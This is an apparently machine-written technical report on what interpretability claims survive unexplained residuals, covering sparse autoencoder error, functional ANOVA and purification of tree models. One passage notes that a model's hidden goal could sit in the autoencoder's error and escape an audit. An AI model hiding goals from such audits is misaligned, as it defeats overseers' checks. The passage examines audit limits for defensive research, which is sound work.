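# What Interpretability Claims Survive When the Unexplained Residual Carries Real Signal

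## What is the unexplained residual, and which claims depend on it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Many of its methods split a model into a part that a person can read and a remainder that a person cannot. The remainder is the residual, meaning whatever the explanation leaves unexplained:

model = readable part + residual

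The residual is seldom zero and often affects the output, so someone can understand the readable part without understanding the whole model. How well the readable part supports a claim about the model depends on the claim.

Sums of this kind are common in the field. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out that additive decompositions underlie both methods for explaining a finished black box (a model too complex to read) and models built to be readable from the start. The two forms that matter most here are splitting a prediction into curves and a remainder, and splitting a vector inside a language model into learned directions and an error.

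### A prediction as curves plus a remainder

A glass-box model is one whose parts a person can read directly. The usual kind is the additive model, which Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here β₀ is a constant, each x_d is one input variable, such as an applicant's income, and each f_d is a curve that can be plotted. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) presents the Explainable Boosting Machine, developed at Microsoft Research, as a leading example. A sum of one-variable curves cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Designers can add terms for pairs of variables, but they usually stop at pairs because the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the order of the interactions.

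Some designers hand the rest to a black box. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a logistic regression, which is a short readable formula, gives a first estimate p_LR(x). A second model, built from many small decision trees, learns to predict the first model's mistakes. The final score is

p(x) = p_LR(x) + α(x) · r̂(x)

cut off at 0 and 1, where r̂(x) is the predicted mistake and α(x) sets how much of it to add. The residual in the sense used here is α(x) · r̂(x), the part of the score that the readable formula does not supply. Statisticians use the same word for the gap between a prediction and the recorded outcome, which is a different quantity: it compares a model with the world, whereas α(x) · r̂(x) compares an explanation with a model.

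The credit paper also computes an "interpretability ratio" for each borrower, which equals one when the correction is zero. The ratio is useful to report but flawed, as the paper notes, because borrowers with a high first estimate tend to get a high ratio from the way it is calculated, however much the correction contributes to the decision.

Other hybrids hide the correction. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a library of models written by coding agents. One of them, HingeEBM, combines a piecewise-linear formula with a hidden Explainable Boosting Machine that corrects the formula's errors. HingeEBM passes 71% of 157 interpretability tests, the same share as a decision tree with four leaves. Its normalised error rank across 65 datasets is 0.19, against 0.59 for the tree (lower is better). The hidden component contributes to the predictions behind that rank, so someone who reads only the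 formula sees only part of the model that was ranked.

An example from Zhang and colleagues makes it plain how far such a reading can go wrong:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The two one-variable terms slope downward, so someone who saw only those would expect a higher x₁ to lower the output. Set x₂ to 2 and raise x₁ from 0 to 1. The output climbs from −0.2 to 0.7, because the interaction term adds 1 while the curve takes away 0.1. (Part of that interaction could sit in the curves instead; functional ANOVA, a theory of when a function splits into effects in only one way, deals with that choice.)

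### An activation as features plus an error

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations, and they don't come as a short list of named variables that can be plotted. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the activations include the residual stream, which is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Despite its name, the residual stream is unrelated to the unexplained residual. Researchers also study the separate outputs that a layer's two components, attention and the multilayer perceptron, add to that sum.

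Single entries of an activation rarely correspond to single concepts. The common explanation, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, adopt as their starting point, is superposition: the network packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has entries by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It works in two steps:

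encode: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decode: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a constant vector to give one score for each entry in a large learned dictionary. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a learned threshold. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by its column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space, then adds the results and a second constant vector to give the reconstruction x̂.

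A feature is one such direction, together with its activation strength. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer the word "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2*, to separate the learned direction from any concept the language model may represent. Their caution is reasonable, and "feature" here always means the learned direction. People label it afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active.

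An SAE is trained to bring x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. L0, the average number of active features, measures this sparsity. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained SAEs on activations with 2,048 to 5,120 entries, using dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features and allowing 50 or 100 of them per activation. Limiting the active features makes x̂ somewhat less accurate but keeps the SAE readable, because a person can look through 50 labels for each token but not 32,000.

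The accuracy it gives up is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Rearranged, this is again a readable part plus a residual:

x = x̂ + e

The equation holds for any SAE, good or bad, because e is defined as whatever makes it true. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the unexplained variance "dark matter". Others use the term only for features too rare for an SAE to learn.

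A small case shows the steps. Take an activation with three entries, x = (4, 3, 1), and a dictionary of four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Let the encoder score each direction by its dot product with x, with no constants added. The scores are 4, 3, 2.6 and −1.6. A TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps the 4 and the 3, so

x̂ = 4 · (1, 0, 0) + 3 · (0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 0)

e = (0, 0, 1)

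The squared length of x is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 and that of e is 1, so the SAE has missed about 4% of the vector by this measure. Suppose a later layer weights the three entries by (1, −1, 2) and adds them. The full activation gives 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 and the reconstruction gives 1, so two thirds of the result comes from the missing 4%. With weights (1, −1, 0), both vectors would give 1 and the error would not affect the result.

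### How large the error is in practice

The standard measure of size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The numerator is the squared length of the error, averaged over many tokens. The denominator is the total variance, where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1.

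Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured 44 publicly released SAEs on the same collection of Wikipedia text and found FVUs from 0.05 to 0.42. The low figures need care. In many language models a few tokens have enormous activations, and these stretch the data so far along one direction that this direction holds most of the variance. An SAE that reproduces the one direction well gets a flattering score. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

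FVU = w · FVU(that direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else)

For the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 0.999. Those SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The gap is smaller in the released SAEs, though for Gemma 3 it is typically a factor of two.

| Language model | SAEs measured | Active features (L0) | FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction |
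|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 24 | 35–127 | 0.12–0.29 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 12 | 20–62 | 0.05–0.26 | 0.11–0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6 | 29–35 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 32 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.15–0.18 |

Figures from different papers are not always comparable. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) calculates "explained variance" without subtracting the average, and it excludes tokens whose squared length exceeds twenty times the median. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting percentage is not one minus the FVU above.

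Researchers also measure how much the error matters to the language model. They remove it by replacing x with x̂ in the middle of a run, then record how much worse the model predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan found that this raised the prediction loss in nine models by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rise was 0.12 nats on a loss of 2.51, using the same SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance.

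### Noise and signal

A large residual can be harmless if it is only noise. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) model a representation as a sparse sum of attribute directions plus an estimation error, which they treat as noise from limited training data. As evidence, they find that different models agree less about rare English words than about common ones. If an SAE's error were this kind of noise, it would make every reading slightly less accurate without hiding any specific information.

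A residual carries signal when it predicts the output or changes it. It predicts the output if knowing both the residual and the readable part allows a better forecast than knowing the readable part alone. It changes the output if altering the residual, with all else held fixed, alters the output. A residual can predict the output without changing it, because it may correlate with the output without helping to produce it. In the hybrid credit model, the correction changes the score by construction, but in a language model only experiments can show whether the residual changes the output.

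Some evidence suggests that the residual carries signal. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map of the activation predicts a good part of the error, so the error is not random noise. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that removing every active feature did not eliminate an effect under study, and gives the part that the SAEs miss as one reason. The rise in loss when reconstructions replace activations also suggests signal, but it has two possible explanations. The model may depend on the missing error, or the reconstruction may disturb later layers simply because it is an unusual input.

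The size of the error is a poor guide to which case holds. He and colleagues found that allowing more active features barely changed the share of variance their SAEs explained, but generally brought the language model's loss closer to its original value. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that two reconstructions with equal error can differ in what a simple linear readout recovers from them, and it trains SAEs to steer the error away from chosen readouts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. For each of six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B, it tested how well the combined effects of features explained the model's behaviour. SAEs with smaller errors were hardly a better basis for predicting what the model would do, as the correlation between FVU and two measures of failure lay between −0.11 and 0.03 across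 three behaviours.

McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and "how much this matters in practice". The answer to the second question varies because people base quite different claims on the part that SAEs do capture.

### Four kinds of claim

The claims below are grouped by what they assert about the model, because the residual affects each kind differently. This grouping was made for this report and is not standard.

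A representation claim holds that an activation encodes a given concept. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that received a prompt in English and began to mix Chinese into its answer. The researchers ranked the features by strength and found that feature 6159, which they identify as a Chinese-language feature, was highly active. Saying that the activations encoded "Chinese" at that point is a representation claim. It depends on x̂ and leaves open whether e holds more information about the same concept.

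The researchers then suppressed the feature, and the stray Chinese disappeared. This supports the causal claim that changing a given feature changes the output in a given way. Their method replaces the activation x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and a negative α weakens the feature. Since x = x̂ + e, the edited activation is x̂ + αd + e. The edit leaves the error e unchanged, so the experiment tests the feature inside the whole model, including the residual.

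Mechanism claims are more ambitious because a named set of parts has to account for a behaviour. One open question in *Gemma Scope 2* is which algorithm Gemma 3 4B has learned for addition. An answer would name the features, and the connections between them, that together produce the sums. If part of the effect runs through the residual e, the named features do not account for that part.

An absence claim is a claim that a model does not represent or use something. Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs partly to help people audit AI agents, and McDougall and colleagues ask whether such tools could verify that a model is not pursuing hidden goals. An auditor might search the whole dictionary, find no feature for a hidden goal and report that the model has none. But the search covers only the directions that the SAE learned, and a goal encoded in another direction could lie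 partly or wholly in e.

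## When is there only one way to split a function into effects?

The terms of a glass-box model are informative only if very different terms could not produce the same predictions, and often such terms exist. Zhang and colleagues begin with the mildest case, in which a constant moves between two curves. For any number Δ, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) gives the same predictions as (f₁(x₁) + Δ) + (f₂(x₂) − Δ). This matters little because both curves keep their shape. Interaction terms are a bigger problem because a whole curve can move into them without changing the predictions.

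### One function, several sets of effects

The function OR takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and equals 1 when at least one of them is 1. Each row below is a complete additive model of OR.

| Version | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | none | 1 if either input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| B | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | −1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 |
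| C | 0.75 | 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) | 0.25 if the inputs differ, −0.25 if they are equal |

In version A, neither variable has any effect of its own. In version B each variable adds one point, and in version C each adds half a point. All three give the same output on all four inputs, so no test of their predictions could distinguish between them.

Version C comes from Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, who write AND in the same form. Let xor be +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal (a "centred" XOR, because it averages to zero over the four inputs). Then

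AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25 · xor

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25 · xor

The arithmetic holds on every input:

| x₁, x₂ | Sum of the two single-variable terms | xor | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 + 0 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 + 0 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1 |
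| 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1 |

In this form, AND and OR have the same main effects (the single-variable terms), and their interactions differ only in sign.

Continuous variables have the same problem. Lengerich and colleagues study the product model common in statistics, one case of which is

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side has two main effects and an interaction, while the right side has an interaction and a constant but no main effects.

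### The conditions that fix the split

Functional ANOVA (the letters stand for "analysis of variance") removes this freedom by restricting what each term may contain. It writes a function of d variables as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x)

with one term f_u for every set u of variables. It also requires each term to average to zero over any one of its own variables while the others stay fixed:

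E[f_u(X_u) | all variables in u except Xᵢ] = 0, for every i in u

The averages run over a stated distribution of the inputs. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding proved that, if the inputs are independent and f has a finite average square, exactly one set of terms meets this condition. The terms also have a simple recipe:

f₀ = E[f]

fᵢ = E[f | Xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ = E[f | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

and so on upwards, each time taking a conditional average and subtracting everything that smaller sets already account for. For AND with two fair coins as inputs, f₀ is 0.25. The average of AND is 0 when x₁ = 0 and 0.5 when x₁ = 1, so f₁ is 0.5(x₁ − 0.5), and what remains at the end is −0.25 · xor. The recipe therefore selects the XOR form and rules out the others.

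The proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose a function had two such decompositions, and subtract one from the other term by term. The differences d_u add up to zero, and each still averages to zero over any of its own variables. For two different sets u and v, some variable belongs to only one of them. Because the inputs are independent, one can average the product d_u · d_v over that variable first, with everything else fixed, and the result is zero. This makes the terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. All the cross-products then drop out of the squared sum:

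0 = E[(Σ d_u)²] = Σ E[d_u²]

A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so the two decompositions are the same, except possibly on inputs that have probability zero. In the geometric description in *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026), the possible terms for each set of variables u form a subspace, the subspaces are at right angles to one another, and each f_u is the projection of f onto the subspace for u.

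The same method resolves the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, in which both single-variable terms, as written, slope downward although the output usually rises. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, the average of min(x₁, X₂) over X₂ rises with x₁ at the rate P(X₂ > x₁). The functional ANOVA curve for x₁ therefore has slope P(X₂ > x₁) − 0.1, so it rises until x₁ reaches about 1.28 and then falls.

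### Shares of variance

Orthogonality also gives each term a share of the output's variance. With the cross-products gone, V(f) = Σ V(f_u), and the Sobol index of a set u is

S_u = V(f_u) / V(f)

These indices are never negative and add up to 1. For AND with fair coins, V(f) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Each of the three terms takes the values ±0.25, so its variance is 0.0625, a third of the total. If a glass-box model of AND shows only the two main-effect curves, its residual is the interaction, which carries the remaining third of the variance.

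Each effect's share of the variance depends on both the function and the input distribution. Suppose each input is 1 with probability 0.9, still independently. The interaction in AND becomes (x₁ − 0.9)(x₂ − 0.9), and the interaction in OR is the negative of this. Its variance is 0.0081 in both cases. AND has a total variance of 0.1539, so the interaction's share falls to 5%. OR is almost always 1, so its total variance is only 0.0099 and the interaction's share is 82%. On these data, the two variables therefore act mostly separately in AND but not in OR, even though the two functions had identical shares with fair coins. Lengerich and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should interpret effects without naming the data distribution.

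### What changes when the inputs depend on each other

Real input variables, such as a borrower's age and income, are rarely independent, and the recipe of conditional averages fails when they aren't. Suppose the two coins match 80% of the time, with probability 0.4 each for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0.1 each for the mixed outcomes. The recipe gives x₁ a main effect of 0.8x₁ − 0.4. That slope is too steep because it also reflects x₂ usually being 1 when x₁ is. The leftover "interaction" then averages 0.24 when x₁ = 0 and −0.24 when x₁ = 1, so it still contains an effect of x₁ alone. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* that the recipe yields a proper decomposition only if the inputs are independent.

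Giles Hooker proposed a replacement in 2007, building on work by Charles Stone in the 1990s. Hooker's weighted version chooses the terms g_u that minimise

∫ (Σ g_u(x_u) − f(x))² w(x) dx

where w is the density of the inputs. Each term must be orthogonal, under w, to every function of a smaller set of its own variables. An interaction between x₁ and x₂ thus has zero correlation with every curve in x₁ and every curve in x₂, but the two curves may correlate with each other. The name for this weaker requirement is hierarchical orthogonality. For AND with the matching coins it gives

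AND = 0.4 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + h

where h is 0.1 when the inputs are equal and −0.4 when they differ. Whatever the value of x₁, x₂ matches it 80% of the time, so h averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, as the condition demands.

The variance no longer splits cleanly, because the two curves move together. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, add the missing covariances to the index:

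S_u = [V(f_u) + Σ Cov(f_u, f_v)] / V(f)

The sum is over the sets v that neither contain u nor lie inside it. With the matching coins, each main effect of AND gets 42% of the variance and the interaction gets 17%. The old formula, V(E[f | X₁]) / V(f), would give each variable 67%, which counts their common part twice. Chastaing and colleagues found the same double counting when they simulated x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs. The old indices for the single variables were 0.64 and 0.65, which add up to more than 1. The new ones were 0.42 and 0.41, with 0.17 for the interaction.

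The reported exact values of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 look like a mistake, because they come from treating x₁x₂ minus its mean as the interaction. When the inputs are correlated, the average of x₁x₂ at a given x₁ varies with x₁, so part of the product belongs in the single-input curves. The simulated interaction value of 0.17 is therefore probably more accurate than 0.22.

The new indices add up to 1, but they can be negative, so they can't always be read as fractions of the variance. For the function 2x₁ − x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the indices are 1.33 and −0.33.

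### When the split is still unique

Dependence also breaks the proof of uniqueness. Cross-products no longer vanish, so large terms might cancel one another and leave a sum of zero. To rule this out, one has to limit how strongly the inputs depend on each other. Chastaing and colleagues require a fixed number M > 0 such that, for every division of the variables into two blocks,

p(x) ≥ M · p(first block) · p(second block)

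In words, no combination of values may be too much rarer than it would be if the blocks were independent. For the matching coins the rarest combination has probability 0.1 against 0.25 under independence, so M is 0.4. From this condition they derive, for n terms,

E[(Σ h_u)²] ≥ δⁿ⁻¹ Σ E[h_u²], with δ = 1 − √(1 − M)

If the terms add up to zero, the left side is zero, so each term on the right must be zero. When the inputs are independent, M = 1 and δ = 1. As M shrinks, δ approaches zero, and the inequality allows large terms to cancel almost completely.

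Il Idrissi and colleagues use weaker conditions. They assume that no group of inputs determines another exactly, and that a matrix built from the strongest possible correlations between functions of different groups is positive definite, which again prevents terms from cancelling. A pair of normal variables with a correlation of 0.5 meets these conditions but not the earlier one. As one variable gets very high and the other very low, the joint density becomes a vanishing fraction of its value under independence, so no M satisfies the earlier condition. The matrix is still positive definite, because the strongest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other is only 0.5.

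No theorem guarantees a unique split when one variable determines another. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model can put the whole effect in either curve. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary data can come close to this. They generated an outcome from three variables, X₁, X₅ and X₆, where X₅ was itself the square of X₃ plus a little noise. Neural additive models, which learn each curve with a small neural network, had a test error of 0.528 with the correct three variables and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who has only the data therefore cannot tell which variable produced the outcome, even if each model's own split is unique. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which concern the terms of a single function, because the two fitted models are different functions.

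### Explicit formulas for dependent inputs

Hooker defines the terms as the solution to a constrained optimisation problem but gives no formula for them. Two papers from 2026 give one. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers variables with finitely many categories. It builds every term from functions whose values are +1, −1 or 0, divided by the probability of the categories in question.

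For the matching coins, the interaction function is 1/0.4 = 2.5 where the inputs agree and −1/0.1 = −10 where they differ. Multiplying by 0.04 gives the 0.1 and −0.4 found above. The method works because each value has been divided by its own probability. Averaging over x₂ multiplies each value by that probability, which leaves +1 and −1, and these add up to zero. The coefficients of the decomposition can then be found by solving a system of linear equations.

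The formula gives a valid decomposition under any dependence, even when some combinations never occur, but the decomposition is unique only if every combination of categories has a positive probability. If (1, 1) never occurs, only three inputs remain, and a constant and two main effects can fit any function on them, so the interaction is redundant. Large tables nearly always have missing combinations. The mushroom dataset that Ferrere and colleagues use has about 10¹⁴ possible combinations but only 8,124 rows. They resolve the ambiguity by trying simple terms first and adding a more complex one only if it can express something new. This preference is sensible, but it does not follow from the data.

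Main effects explain much more of some models' output than of others'. They reproduced the model's output almost perfectly in the mushroom data, explained 45% of the variance for a model of the board game Connect-4, and explained 0.3% for a transformer that classifies poker hands. The value of a poker hand depends on how its cards combine, so nearly everything the poker model does is in the residual, and correct curves for the single variables are almost no guide to how the model behaves.

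Ferrere and colleagues also score each variable's importance by dividing every term equally among its variables. For the poker model, they kept 5,000 of the basic functions and divided the residual equally among all ten variables. This makes the scores add up to the prediction, but dividing the residual equally is purely a convention, since they had no evidence of which variables it depends on.

Continuous variables need infinitely many functions, so the coefficients might not be unique or stable. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) takes products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that each integrate to zero, and divides them by the density of the variables involved. It proves that the result is a Riesz basis, so every function has exactly one set of coefficients, and a small change in the function changes them only slightly. The proof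 assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded box and that their density stays between two positive constants. These assumptions exclude normal variables, which are unbounded, and data with empty regions inside the box.

In trials on six datasets, terms for single variables and pairs reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance in the outputs of neural networks, tree ensembles and additive models. The missing variance can come from estimation error rather than higher-order interaction. A neural additive model is a sum of one-variable curves, so its true main effects would reproduce it completely, but the estimated terms for the one trained on California house prices reproduced only 94% of its variance. The other 6% must come from the estimation, which uses a limited number of polynomials and an approximate density. The paper leaves a statistical analysis of such errors to later work.

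### Unique but not necessarily meaningful

The conditions make the decomposition unique, but other conditions are possible. At each step, Il Idrissi and colleagues take the part of a function that is orthogonal to all the simpler terms, and they acknowledge that a different choice could lead to a different decomposition. Functional ANOVA puts as much as it can into the simple terms, which suits someone who wants to read curves but suits other purposes less well. For example, if a bank approves a loan only when an applicant passes two checks, "both checks must pass" describes the rule better than "each check adds half a point, with a correction that depends on whether they agree". Purification, the algorithm Lengerich and colleagues use to compute the decomposition for tree-based models, would turn the first description into the second.

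Zhang and colleagues object that a single identifiable model may not give full insight into the data. When variables overlap strongly, several small sets of them predict about equally well, and an algorithm that always returns the same set is still choosing it arbitrarily. That may be good enough for automating a decision, where predictable behaviour matters most. For understanding the data, they would rather give experts a range of good models to compare.

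A more specific problem appears when analysts compare two populations. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, ask why average outcomes differ between, say, two hospitals. Either the patients differ, or similar patients fare differently. Suppose the outcome follows the same function, x₁ + x₂, in both hospitals, with independent inputs that average zero, except that x₁ averages μ in hospital K. Only the patients differ. Functional ANOVA nevertheless gives different terms:

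| | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital H | 0 | x₁ | x₂ |
| Hospital K | μ | x₁ − μ | x₂ |

An analyst who compares the x₁ terms on the patients of hospital H finds a difference of −μ and concludes that x₁ affects outcomes differently in the two places. The constants differ by +μ, so the total is right, but the attribution to x₁ is wrong. Quintero and colleagues show that accumulated local effects, an alternative decomposition that adds up the function's local slopes, can produce the same kind of error. They also prove that functional ANOVA avoids this error for every function only if the two populations have the same distribution of inputs.

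An older version of functional ANOVA averages over a uniform distribution regardless of the data, and in this example the difference between its x₁ terms is zero. The two versions therefore give different results for the same pair of hospitals, although each provides a unique split. For inputs with countably many values, and under some smoothness conditions, Quintero and colleagues prove that a decomposition can always avoid this misattribution only if it ignores the input distribution. But a uniform average includes combinations of inputs that never occur, where a trained model's output can be arbitrary. Avoiding those combinations was a main reason for weighting by the data.

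## What does purification change, and what does it leave in the residual?

Functional ANOVA defines a unique split, but trained models rarely come in that form. Lengerich and colleagues convert them by purification, which moves everything simpler terms can express out of the interactions without changing any prediction. Their algorithm works on models built from decision trees. A tree divides each input variable's range into intervals and gives a constant output within each combination of them, so an interaction between two variables is a table of numbers.

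### Moving averages out of a table

The algorithm starts with the interactions that involve the most variables and works down. For a table with two variables, it goes as follows:

1. Take a row, in which x₁ has one value and x₂ varies. Calculate the mean of its cells, weighting each cell by how often that combination of inputs occurs.
2. Subtract the mean from every cell in the row, and add it to the curve for x₁ at that value of x₁.
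3. Do the same for the other rows and then for the columns, whose means go to the curve for x₂.
4. Repeat until every row and column has a mean of zero.
5. Move the mean of each curve into the constant.

No prediction changes, because whatever leaves the table enters a curve for exactly the same inputs.

Suppose a model stores all of AND in its interaction table, and its two curves are flat at zero. The table below shows how the algorithm runs on this model for the two pairs of coins used earlier: the fair, independent coins (a weight of 0.25 for every combination) and the matching coins (0.4 for each equal combination and 0.1 for each unequal one). The last two columns give each curve's values at 0 and at 1, before step 5.

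| Weights | Stage | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 | Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | After rows | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| | After columns (final) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| | After rows | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
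| | After columns | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 | 0, 0.8 | −0.16, 0.16 |
| | Limit | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15, 0.65 | −0.25, 0.25 |

With equal weights, one pass is enough. With unequal weights, correcting the columns shifts the row means away from zero, to 0.096 and −0.096, because the two rows weight the columns differently. The algorithm then needs more passes, each of which reduces the row means to 36% of their previous size. If the coins matched 90% of the time, each pass would reduce them only to 64%.

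Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass purifies a table whenever the weights are equal along the rows or along the columns. Otherwise the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so each extra decimal place takes about the same number of additional passes. In their simulations with random tables and weights, the first pass moved almost everything.

Purification gives the same terms as the earlier functional ANOVA. Each curve rises by half a point under both distributions, but the interaction accounts for one third of the variance with equal weights and one sixth with unequal weights.

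### What changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of model. XGB2 is an ensemble of boosted trees, each up to two splits deep, and its training does not favour curves over interactions. GA2M, the method behind the Explainable Boosting Machine, fits the curves first and then the interactions. Nobody knows the true distribution of the inputs, so they tried three sets of weights: uniform, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two.

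On California house prices from the 1990 census, XGB2's interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification. Lengerich and colleagues trace this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. It may have arisen because a point with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco is out at sea. The artefact disappeared after purification.

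COMPAS is a score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which courts use in bail decisions. The team trained additive models to imitate the score, and others to predict actual reoffending, on records from Broward County, Florida. Many single-variable effects that boosted trees learned directly had the opposite sign to those in GA2M and in the purified XGB2. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a characteristic raises the score, depending on which version they read. The choice of weights also changed the size of the effects. (The paper is inconsistent about whether it changed any signs.)

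The third set of models predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III records. Purification barely altered GA2M's curve for age but visibly altered XGB2's. It altered even GA2M's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement involved in many interactions, and the curve's shape near a level of 50 depended on the weights. Fitting the curves first therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

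Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the model's predictions, so this noise must already have been in the interactions, where someone who looked only at the original curves would have missed it.

Purification can change the conclusion of an experiment. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) tested random forests on simulated genetic data from five formulas, and the results suggested that forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas and found that four had interactions of identical strength and the fifth had none, but the main effects differed by up to a factor of three. On this reading, the forests found interactions more easily when the variables involved also had strong main effects.

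### Purifying without a known distribution

Mass-moving needs a weight for every cell, and with many variables, most combinations are too rare to estimate their frequency. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, avoids this problem by using a data sample and decomposing one tree at a time, since a small tree involves only a few variables. TreeHFD fits all the tables for a tree together by least squares. It penalises any difference between their sum and the tree's output, and any row or column whose mean over the sample is not zero. Adding the results across trees gives the terms for the whole model.

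Bénard compared these terms with those from TreeSHAP, a widely used method that can divide a tree model's predictions among single variables and pairs. A pure interaction has zero correlation with the curves of its own variables, so any correlation indicates impurity. Across seven public datasets, the largest such correlation in each ranged from 0.003 to 0.07 for TreeHFD and from 0.13 to 0.85 for TreeSHAP. In the California data, the interaction of latitude and longitude accounted for 16% of the output's variance under TreeSHAP, but only 4% under TreeHFD. The TreeSHAP interaction included the lower house prices in the north and east of the state, which TreeHFD assigns to the separate curves for latitude and longitude.

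As noted earlier, part of the product x₁x₂ belongs in the curves when the inputs are correlated. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, Bénard's formula gives each variable a main effect of

ρ(x² − 1) / (1 + ρ²)

and it follows that the pure interaction holds a share of ((1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²))² of the variance. For independent variables this is 100%, and for a correlation of 0.5 it is 36%.

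### Pure and impure residuals

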